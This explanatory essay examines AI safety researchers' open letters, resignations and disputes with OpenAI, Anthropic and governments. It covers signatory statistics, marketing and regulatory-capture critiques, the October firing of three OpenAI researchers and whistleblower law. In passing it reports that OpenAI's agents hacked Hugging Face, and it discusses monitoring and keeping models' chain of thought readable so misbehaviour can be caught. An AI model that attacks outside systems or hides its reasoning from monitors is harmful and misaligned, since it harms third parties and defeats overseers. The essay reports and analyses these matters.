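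The same copy lists 533 signatories from Anthropic, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Because these are lists of employees, readers can estimate what share of each company signed, which is impossible for a letter open to everyone. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces one such estimate, based on workforce sizes from LinkedIn. It puts the share at 9.8 per cent for Anthropic, 3.3 per cent for OpenAI and 1.9 per cent for Google DeepMind.

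These shares may be too low. According to the LinkedIn figures, the three companies have more than 26,000 staff, but in March Glass.ai had found only about 11,000 at those companies and xAI combined. If the smaller number is right, roughly one employee in ten signed. Those who did not sign may have disagreed with the letter, been busy, or not known about it.

Most signatories were probably not safety researchers. Even if Anthropic had twice the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai counted, more than half of its signatories had other jobs. The list includes a recruiter, an account executive, a network engineer and people who train new models. The letter is therefore better evidence of worry among company staff in general than of opinion in the safety community.

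The signatories also disagreed about what they had signed. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that there should be a plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that companies and countries must coordinate to slow down for people to survive. A third OpenAI employee was proud to sign but opposed to stopping.

The letter's wording was loose enough to suit all its signatories. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the phrase "emerging risks" let readers think of recent security incidents when signatories meant machines that replace humanity. Thezvi agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate, but defends it as necessary to get so many important people to sign. Both may be right. A letter like this is good evidence that its signatories will accept the mildest reading of the text, but only weak evidence that they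 believe the strongest one.

Employers also influenced this letter more than the earlier ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. For staff at either company, signing was therefore much less risky than criticizing their employer, and some may have thought it would please their managers. This could partly explain why Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, though Anthropic may also attract more people worried about AI. Still, not everyone felt safe, since 267 of the first 1,134 signatories were anonymous.

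Employees sometimes sign letters that are awkward for their employers. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI called for limits on military AI while both companies were reportedly negotiating a government arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. That letter is stronger evidence of independent opinion because its signatories risked more by signing it.

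### Prizes and inside knowledge

Organizers usually put the most impressive names first. The list of signatories to the 2023 statement on extinction begins with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize, for their work on deep learning. The 2026 list begins with the chief scientists of Thinking Machines, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Others also appeal to the authority of Turing Award winners. The magazine Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites warnings from three of them, Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies whether people can control advanced AI, says on its website that a Turing Award winner has highlighted its work. Sceptics can cite Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 award with Hinton and Bengio and has long dismissed the fear that AI will wipe out humanity.

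The award shows that all three men understand neural networks extremely well, so a warning from two of them refutes the idea that only people ignorant of the technology fear it. Their warning also carries some weight because it is uncomfortable to warn about the results of one's own life's work. But the award cannot show which of the three is right, since they all have it.

The judges did not award the prize for forecasting either. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends on how companies compete and what governments do, as well as on how neural networks learn. Hinton's own forecasting record is mixed. He was right about neural networks, which he worked on for decades while most of his colleagues thought they had little future. But in 2016 he said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, and hospitals still need radiologists.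 Prizes also go to people whose unusual bets succeeded, so researchers who were just as confident about a different method, and wrong, do not appear at the top of open letters.

A large survey avoids some of these problems because its respondents aren't chosen for their fame. Officials can learn more about how common a fear is among experts from AI Impacts' results than from any list of prizewinners, but they still have to examine the argument behind the fear to judge whether it is sound.

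Company employees claim authority based on their inside knowledge. The "Right to Warn" signatories wrote that they were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. Korbak and his co-authors write that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), two reporters write that the dozens of company employees they had talked to sounded increasingly alarmed, and that it would be reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does. The reporters also admit that such vague warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise".

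Access to an unreleased model helps an employee judge what the model can do now and what the public will see in a few months. It helps much less in judging whether some later model will escape control, because nobody has seen that model. The employee's advantage over outsiders also ends when the company releases the model or lets them investigate it.

Employees could therefore earn trust by writing down specific predictions about the next six months and depositing them with someone independent. If their forecasts were consistently better than those of well-informed outsiders, officials would have reason to give their other warnings more weight. Officials would still have to be cautious about predictions of extinction, since skill at short-term forecasts may not carry over to much longer ones.

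### Whether the warnings are marketing

A common reply to all these letters is that warnings about AI help companies sell it. A company that says its product could destroy the world is also telling customers and investors that the product is very powerful. Anthropic has used the danger in its advertising. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a commercial about asking the "hard questions" about AI.

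The warnings do not seem to be mainly marketing, because people with nothing to sell give them too. Many professors have signed these letters, and AI Impacts found similar fears among AI researchers in general. If the warnings were marketing, the companies would also want their staff to talk about extinction as much as possible, but thezvi argues that they discourage it and that the most worried people feel they have to resign before they can speak.

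Jacob Coxon, who had trained new models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes him saying this was "not a marketing stunt". He said that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and sound more frightened in private. If so, they are understating their fears in public, whereas people using fear as marketing would exaggerate it. Coxon is only one witness, but the *Axios* reporters heard similar fears from others inside the companies.

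Coxon had signed "Pacing the Frontier", and so had Robert O'Callahan, who later resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper. Neither man was a safety researcher, so neither was trying to win a bigger budget for safety work. Both also gave up their jobs, a far greater sacrifice than signing their names, though this doesn't make them right.

These arguments clear most employees but not the companies. A company could gain from a general warning written by its own marketing staff and still silence an employee who calls the company reckless. Executives could also fully believe a warning and use it to raise money. And a warning can work as publicity whatever the intent behind it. FLI wanted companies to stop, but its letter also described their models as rivals to human intelligence. When critics complained that this fed the hype, FLI answered that the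 systems really were that capable. This is a fair defence of the letter's accuracy, but it doesn't answer the complaint about hype.

### Whether the warnings are a bid for favourable rules

Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Large AI companies might exaggerate the danger to get rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. One way to check this is to look at whom the demands in the four letters would have burdened.

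The six-month pause would have set back the leading companies most, especially OpenAI, and OpenAI's competitors were best placed to gain. Emad Mostaque, who ran the rival company Stability AI, signed the letter, and so did Elon Musk, who was about to start an AI company. FLI replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. Either way, the letter was clearly not an attempt by the market leader to protect itself. "Right to Warn" was not one either, since its demands would have given the companies new obligations and nothing in return. The extinction statement did not ask for any particular rule, so executives could sign it without committing themselves to anything.

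The suspicion is more reasonable for "Pacing the Frontier". A slowdown that applied to every company at once would let the leaders keep their lead. Government support might also make it legal for them to agree on a slower pace. Competition law could otherwise hinder such an agreement, as Geoff Penington of OpenAI remarked when he signed. But limits on the most advanced models would bind the largest companies first, and the letter does not specify the limits, so it is impossible to tell from the text alone which companies they would favour.

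A dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, bears more directly on the charge. Shortly before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, other AI companies signed a letter in favour of such models, but Anthropic did not. According to Willison, it published its own position, in which Amodei warned that people could misuse AI models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He also wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers. Anthropic said it had never called for a ban on open-weight models. But a crackdown on distillation would protect its business from cheaper rivals, so its commercial interest and its stated fears both give it reason to support one. Learning which matters more would require finding a rule that reduces the danger but hurts Anthropic's business, and seeing whether the company supports it.

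### The Palisade interviews

In autumn 2026 Palisade Research released filmed interviews with 12 people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more, which he called "ridiculously high", as The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports.

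These figures do not describe the typical employee. The Czech technology site SMARTmania describes the sample in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. It had filmed 22 interviews but at first released only 12, which may have been the more striking ones.

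Palisade Research also has a stake in the subject. Its executive director, Jeffrey Ladish, is the only former Anthropic employee in the series. Palisade said in a fundraising appeal, *Help keep AI under human control*, that it had about seven months of money left and wanted to hire people for science communication. Former employees are free of their old employer's pressure, but some now run organizations that depend on public concern about AI.

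The interviews are more useful as evidence of motives. Palisade's site addresses whether it is all marketing, and Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* highlights the reply of DeepMind researcher Mary Phuong, who said that viewers should certainly distrust her because the company pays her. Her admission does not prove that she is right, but it seems unlikely to help Google sell anything.

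Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how far the race is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop on their own. Many of the 2026 signatories took the opposite view, that no company can slow down unless its rivals do. This view may be correct, but it is also convenient for executives, because it lets them warn about the danger while they keep building.

Employees who stay also need a justification. Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. A safety researcher who says this is at least making a claim about the job itself, and other people can check whether the work makes models safer. An engineer who trains more powerful models would have a harder time making that claim.

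Executives decide what their companies build and when to release it, so their decisions are better evidence than their signatures of how seriously they take the danger. Most employees can only argue, refuse a task or leave. The best evidence of either group's motives would be what they said when they expected no outsider to hear. Some of that may eventually become public, because people who sue a company can demand its internal messages.

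## Case histories of conflict with companies

Researchers who think their employer is taking too much risk can argue inside the company, speak out in public or leave. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have done all three since 2020, and some gave up money or lost their jobs. Most details of these cases come from people on one side of the dispute.

### Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI, 2020 to 2021

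Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues the next year. *'Gambling with our lives'*, a CNN article carried by KSL, says they were concerned about OpenAI's safety procedures and argued that their own approach was more responsible. They did not campaign in public. OpenAI said it supported the move and expected the new group to focus more on research than products.

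Because the two sides parted politely, outsiders know little about what the founders had asked for or what OpenAI had offered them. The founders gained control of a company's safety policy, which they could not have had as employees. OpenAI lost some of its most senior internal critics, who became its competitors.

### Altman's removal and return, 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had a duty to humanity rather than to investors, dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Its complaint was more about his honesty than about any particular safety decision. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Altman allegedly misled one board member into believing that a second wanted a third removed. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, reportedly compiled 20 examples of Altman misleading executives.

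The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the staff accept the decision. About 95 per cent of employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, and many threatened to follow him to Microsoft. He was back within five days. Some signatories had a financial motive, since employees had been about to sell shares at a high price, but the board had also explained itself badly. Several of the staff most concerned about safety, including Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, appear not to have signed, though Leike called on the board to resign.

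Investigators later concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board in March 2024. The Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information, which makes the finding less reassuring.

### The Superalignment departures, 2024

Sutskever and Leike also led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power. Leike argued with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time before he resigned in May 2024, the same week as Sutskever. He wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

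Transformer counted eight safety-minded people who had recently left OpenAI. OpenAI had fired two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo, the journalists who broke the story, could not establish what the information was. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI.

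OpenAI closed the Superalignment team within days of Leike's resignation and said it was integrating the group more deeply into its other research. John Schulman took over Leike's role but left that August. Kokotajlo told Fortune that resignations had by then greatly reduced the staff working on the risks of human-level AI. The policy researcher Miles Brundage left in October. He blamed competition as well as OpenAI, writing that companies are encouraged to cut corners because they cannot easily make believable promises about safety or check each other's (Fortune, 2024).

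The departing staff did win a dispute about their exit agreements. The agreements contained a non-disparagement clause, which barred them from criticizing the company. Anyone who broke it risked losing shares potentially worth millions of dollars. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said it had never cancelled the shares of anyone who refused to sign. The threat could still keep people quiet. Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose his shares. After the agreements became public in May 2024, Altman said he was embarrassed by them. OpenAI released most former employees from the clause and told them they would keep their shares.

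OpenAI gave way on the agreements within about a week but not on Leike's complaint about computing power. It lost very little by dropping the clause, and defending it in public would have been embarrassing. A fifth of its computing power was worth a great deal of money, and few outsiders could check how much the team had received.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic, September 2026

Anthropic had largely avoided public criticism from departing staff. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research Team, resigned and wrote in a public letter that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not name any specific company decision, and Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics".

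Jacob Coxon, aged 27, was more direct when he resigned on 7 September. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was "acting responsibly". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing to build superintelligence first because they believed no rival would be as careful.

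Two of Anthropic's senior researchers backed him without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. (This figure is from Nolan, who quotes his post directly; CNN reported under 10 per cent.) Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Anthropic's spokesperson did not dispute any of this and said the company had always been open about the risks and had built some of the industry's strongest safeguards.

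CNN reported that Coxon's post gained attention after Hubinger endorsed it. Exit and voice, Hirschman's terms for leaving and complaining, reinforced each other in this case. Leaving freed Coxon to accuse the company of recklessness, and his senior colleagues' support made it hard to dismiss him as a junior employee with a grievance.

Within days Altman and Amodei both endorsed "pacing" AI development, and Altman promised to give outside evaluators more access to OpenAI. Coxon's resignation was not the only pressure on them, and they might have said the same things without it. OpenAI's agents had hacked the software company Hugging Face in July, and more than a thousand AI company employees had already signed "Pacing the Frontier". In late August the testing nonprofit METR had published its report on the hack, which had alarmed Coxon himself.

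### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers, October 2026

Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, had been the company's technical contact for METR's investigation. On 1 October OpenAI dismissed him and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, by Wall Street Journal reporters in Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account.

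The three wanted AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. Since late 2024, many models have written out their reasoning before answering, and people can read this "chain of thought" to see what a model is planning. A model that wrote down less of its reasoning might be more capable, but it would be harder to catch misbehaving. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that companies should keep the chain of thought readable. Wang and leaders from several companies were among the co-authors.

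In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for all companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted it in an OpenAI discussion channel whose members included Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. Balesni says that OpenAI allowed him to talk to Greenblatt about it and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

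Meanwhile, Korbak was arguing inside OpenAI that METR needed more access. Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry. METR then hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the agents' records, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's own system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

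On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made the model more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", and OpenAI began to look for the source. Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving the site any confidential information. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of their Signal chats deleted messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

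Each of them reports hearing a different reason:

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher reports | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Monitoring models' reasoning; contact for METR | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details |
| Balesni | Testing alignment; the cross-company proposal | Speaking too much to outside safety groups, with a hint that he had leaked secrets | He never shared company secrets |
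| Wang | Co-leading work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

On 8 October Korbak and two colleagues published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, saying that they had acted within the scope of their jobs and the company's norms at the time. They wrote that they had no reason to leak the Astra story because it undermined their own work on an agreement between companies. They asked OpenAI to honour its promise to outside evaluators, keep its models' reasoning readable, and write down how staff may work with external safety groups. They also asked for the letter to be circulated inside the company.

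OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They agreed that the whole industry had to keep models' reasoning readable, and denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons. A spokeswoman later said that Signal was not an approved channel, that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself.

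There are at least three possible explanations. The researchers may have broken an important rule that OpenAI has not disclosed. OpenAI may have been looking for a leaker and punished people who were merely close to the suspect. Or it may have wanted to get rid of three critics, as Balesni and Korbak believe.

OpenAI had some reason to worry about secrecy. Weeks earlier, police had arrested a man for allegedly bugging its meeting rooms, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI had also tolerated open dissent until then. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes a post in which Korbak said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. This is weak evidence against the third explanation, unless OpenAI had become less tolerant by autumn.

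OpenAI's silence counts against it, because it could have told the researchers privately what they had done, even though employers often have good reason not to discuss a dismissal in public. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the researchers with any specific concerns and predicted that it would not. The researchers' case is weaker without the deleted messages, which might have shown that they had passed on nothing confidential. The public evidence shows that OpenAI handled the dismissals badly but does not establish its motive.

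### After the dismissals

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR. Instead, OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR and three other evaluators, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four will examine unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that the agreements still fall short of what Altman promised in September because the evaluators will not have the same access as employees. Apollo, for example, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms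 it or Apollo can establish it independently.

That last term matters more after the dismissals. Wang said she was worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Evaluators can examine a model without employees' help, but they may not know which of thousands of records to look at unless someone tells them.

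On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman to ask what the three had shared and with whom, and asked him to promise not to dismiss staff for sharing safety information. Their letter, described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), also raised an earlier warning from two OpenAI employees, who had told executives months before the Hugging Face hack that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

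On the day of the Democrats' letter, OpenAI announced that it had replayed the hack with its new monitoring system, which raised an alarm more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI ran the test itself, and an attack is easier to detect when engineers already know what it looked like. Still, the result suggests that the two employees had been right about something important, and that OpenAI fixed the problem only after the hack had done damage.

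### Loyalty to an employer and to a profession

Korbak and Balesni both got into trouble over conversations with safety researchers outside OpenAI. Companies need such contacts, because the best way to check a safety claim is to let an independent expert try to refute it. But a description of a new model design could be worth billions of dollars to a rival.

Within a few months, Greenblatt wrote a proposal to limit what OpenAI and its rivals could build, worked on an inquiry that OpenAI had authorized, and was suspected of being a leaker. An employee could therefore message him as part of the job on one day and be dismissed for it on another. METR later hired him.

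Older professions have rules for such conflicts. An accountant who discovers fraud can cite a written code, and a professional body can punish anyone who ignores it. AI safety has neither, so a researcher who feels a duty to the field must guess what an employer will tolerate. The three asked OpenAI for written rules partly for this reason.

Anthropic has been clearer about what its employees may share. Under its agreement, it gives METR's staff "employee-like access" and tells employees to share information with them, except in certain categories. Model architecture is excluded because Anthropic considers it especially likely to leak. The agreement would protect an employee in Korbak's position, who needed to discuss what a group of agents had done. It would not have helped Balesni much, because he wanted to discuss which architectures companies should refuse to build. Companies have the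 strongest commercial reason to keep their designs secret, but safety researchers cannot agree on limits to those designs without discussing them in some form.

### Shaya Zarkesh's letter to his former colleagues

Shaya Zarkesh had a different complaint, that Anthropic's own good intentions were distorting its judgement. He joined the company in October 2024, did research on training models to use computers, and came to lead a research infrastructure team. He left in the late summer of 2026. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, which he published on 26 November and updated on 1 December, set out an argument in several steps:

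1. Anthropic's staff believe that the company is more likely than its rivals to use powerful AI well.
2. They therefore have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead.
3. This makes it easier to relax a safety policy that might slow the company down. Zarkesh's examples include its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions, which it has since dropped.
4. The argument works only if the rivals are untrustworthy, so employees have a reason to go on thinking badly of them.
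5. An agreement to slow down requires companies to trust each other, and Anthropic's distrust makes one harder to reach.

Zarkesh credited Anthropic with letting in external evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. He still doubted that the world was better off because the company existed. He asked his former colleagues to question their view of competitors. He praised OpenAI for publishing figures on how well its models predict text, which could help companies agree on a pace, but acknowledged that OpenAI might also have chosen a measure that favored it.

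The fourth step is the most useful because people can test it. If Zarkesh is right, Anthropic's staff should think worse of OpenAI than equally well-informed people who work for neither company. The test would have to include questions with known answers, such as whether OpenAI kept a particular promise, because on other questions a low opinion of OpenAI might be accurate. People who remember the 2024 exit agreements may feel that it is.

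Zarkesh's own change of mind is open to a similar objection. He says he recognized the extent of his motivated reasoning only after he left. But someone who gave up a good job also has a reason to believe that leaving was right, and he spent the next three months talking to employees of other companies, safety researchers and journalists. His account is good evidence of how the argument feels from the inside, but it does not show how many of his colleagues reason this way.

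### What gives researchers leverage

Companies listen to employees they cannot easily replace. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks criticism from staff has achieved a great deal for the effort involved, because many people at the companies want to do the right thing and executives fear that staff will conclude they work for "the bad guys" and leave. A bad reputation also makes hiring harder, because the best candidates have several offers.

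The cases at OpenAI suggest that the power to influence a company by threatening to quit belongs mainly to large groups, or to people who build the models. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave in 2023 and got the board's decision reversed within days. Eight safety-minded people left in 2024, and OpenAI closed their team. A company may fall behind if it loses its best engineers, but it can keep releasing products without its safety researchers, at least until something goes wrong. Safety researchers therefore gain the most when colleagues in other jobs support them.

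In September 2026 both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic perhaps within weeks and at a valuation of nearly $2 trillion. A public quarrel could have cost them a lot of money, but employees who owned shares had the same reason to avoid one.

Secrecy also weakens researchers because an employee who cannot describe a dangerous test result has to ask the public to trust them, and the company can call the warning vague. Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR's report on Hugging Face probably had more effect than most warnings because OpenAI had let outsiders see the records.

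The strongest argument for staying is that a less worried person may take the job and not do what the researcher would have done, such as insist on another test before a release. The strongest argument for leaving is that skilled staff speed up the company's work even when they disagree with it, and their presence reassures outsiders.

Whether to stay therefore depends on the job. A safety researcher whose objections sometimes delay a release has more reason to stay than an engineer like Coxon, whose work made models more capable. It also depends on whether anyone listens, which researchers can check by deciding in advance what would have to happen within six months for them to stay.

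### Proposals for staff organizations

In late 2026, Scott Alexander proposed on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that employees who want to stay could bargain together. He mentioned an existing group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, that helps interested employees. Alexander does not think they need a formal union. In his view, two people who call themselves the "OpenAI Safety Union" would have legal protection if they acted together. They could demand fair disciplinary procedures, independent evaluators by a fixed date, or information on how much computing power goes to safety.

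In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union, and two people can be enough. But the Act does not cover supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct others, and the Supreme Court has also excluded managers. Hubinger, Marks and other team leaders might therefore have no protection, though they are among the employees a company would least want to lose.

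The purpose of the action also matters, because the Act protects employees who act over their pay and working conditions. The Supreme Court has extended this protection to some wider causes, but only if they are closely enough connected to the workers' interests as employees. Alexander accepts that the danger of human extinction would probably not qualify. He suggests choosing issues that affect both safety and work, such as the automation of researchers' own jobs.

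One of the safest demands employees could make together would be for written rules on talking to outside evaluators, because such rules concern what their employer can discipline them for. Jointly refusing to build a less readable model would be much riskier. Employees who refuse one task but carry on with the rest of their work usually have no protection, since the law treats this as a partial strike. A company may not dismiss employees for an ordinary strike over working conditions, but it may hire permanent replacements and need only offer the strikers their jobs back as places open up.

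Alexander's boldest idea is a deal between staff at rival companies. OpenAI employees would refuse to build a dangerous design, and Anthropic employees would promise to strike if their company built it. He argues that competition law treats agreements between unions more leniently than those between companies. This is broadly true when unions pursue their members' interests as workers, but in 1945 the Supreme Court held that unions lose their exemption from competition law if they join with employers to restrain trade. A deal that executives had quietly encouraged would be vulnerable, and Alexander himself says it might be on the border of legality.

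Alexander's argument relies less on the law than on the difficulty of replacing leading researchers. He argues that dismissing dozens of them at once would hurt a company whether or not a court later ruled against it. This is probably true of the people who train the best models, but they have shown less interest in striking over safety than in signing letters. Alexander also thinks they should act soon, because AI that automates research could make them replaceable as early as 2027.

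### Whistleblower protection

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes or breaches of regulations. They offer little help to an AI researcher who reports a dangerous model, because building one may be legal. California tried to fill this gap with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. It protects certain employees of frontier developers who report company activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if no other law forbids those activities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

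The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which probably leaves out people like Coxon and Zarkesh. It also covers only reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with power over the employee or the problem. A researcher who posts a warning on social media or confides in a nonprofit evaluator cannot rely on it.

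Both limits are relevant to OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang. All three worked on safety, so the law might well cover them. Their internal complaints about unreadable models could count as reports if they described a specific enough danger. Korbak believes that OpenAI dismissed him for raising such concerns, and the law might help him if he could prove it. But he and Balesni say OpenAI cited their contact with outside groups, and the law's list does not include private evaluators. Adding evaluators to the list would be a modest change now that companies have invited them into their offices.

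Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 applies to Google DeepMind's staff in London. It protects all kinds of workers who report crimes or dangers to health or safety. The protection is strongest for reports to an employer or an official regulator, and the conditions are stricter for disclosures to the press.

Even good laws do not help employees if the company can identify them and push them out for some other stated reason. Alexander warns that companies check how often each person opened a leaked document, and that someone who complains internally and then goes to outsiders is easy to trace. The ease of tracing them punishes people for raising a concern with their managers first, as most companies say they want. He recommends talking to a lawyer before complaining internally or going to outsiders, and names Psst, a nonprofit that advises worried technology workers.

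### Objections that worked

Public cases give a gloomy picture of internal objection, partly because neither companies nor researchers have much reason to publicize a compromise. In a hypothetical example, researchers at a company object to 100 decisions in a year. Managers quietly accept 60 of the objections, the researchers drop 35, and five end in resignations that make the news. An outsider who knew only about those five would conclude that objecting never works.

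Disputes that employees quietly lose can also go unrecorded. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI without a public statement after sending colleagues a message that accused the company of turning his research team into a propaganda arm. His case is known only because the message reached the press. Others have presumably left or given up just as quietly, so the gaps in the record could make companies look either better or worse than they are.

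Protests by company employees have sometimes succeeded. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI weapons. Few of the protesters were AI safety researchers, but they had many advantages that safety researchers want, including large numbers, scarce skills and a specific demand. Google dropped the weapons promise in 2025, so a company can reverse a concession once the pressure has gone.

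The successes in AI safety are smaller. In 2024, OpenAI withdrew its threat to former employees' shares. It also let METR investigate the Hugging Face hack, though Korbak wanted the investigators to have more access. Anthropic agreed to rewrite part of a draft federal law it had been circulating privately, after critics complained that the draft would stop American states from setting their own safety rules. Wiblin urged Anthropic's employees to keep pressing the company, because it had not agreed to let states halt a dangerous training run.

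Internal records would be much better evidence than any of these stories. A company could let an evaluator count how often safety staff had asked for a delay or an extra test in the past year, and how often they got it. California may obtain some of these records through a lawsuit. Its attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack and other incidents. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports his complaint that the company has so far answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts and other public information. OpenAI says it has been transparent and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. If the case goes ahead, the court could order OpenAI to hand over its internal messages, including any from employees whose objections never became public.

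## Case histories of dealings with governments

Governments need AI safety researchers because few civil servants can test an advanced AI model or tell whether a company's account of it is right. The researchers need governments too, because only a state can make every company follow the same rule. Since 2023 some researchers have taken government jobs, and others have advised or lobbied politicians. A growing number have come into conflict with politicians who consider their warnings exaggerated or self-serving.

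### Researchers as officials

In 2023 Britain created a Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. Hardly anyone outside the AI companies knew how to test a leading model for dangerous abilities, so the government recruited from those companies and the nonprofits around them. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became research director. Jade Leung, from OpenAI's governance team, became chief technology officer. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits the institute with attracting top technical staff and inspiring similar bodies in other countries.

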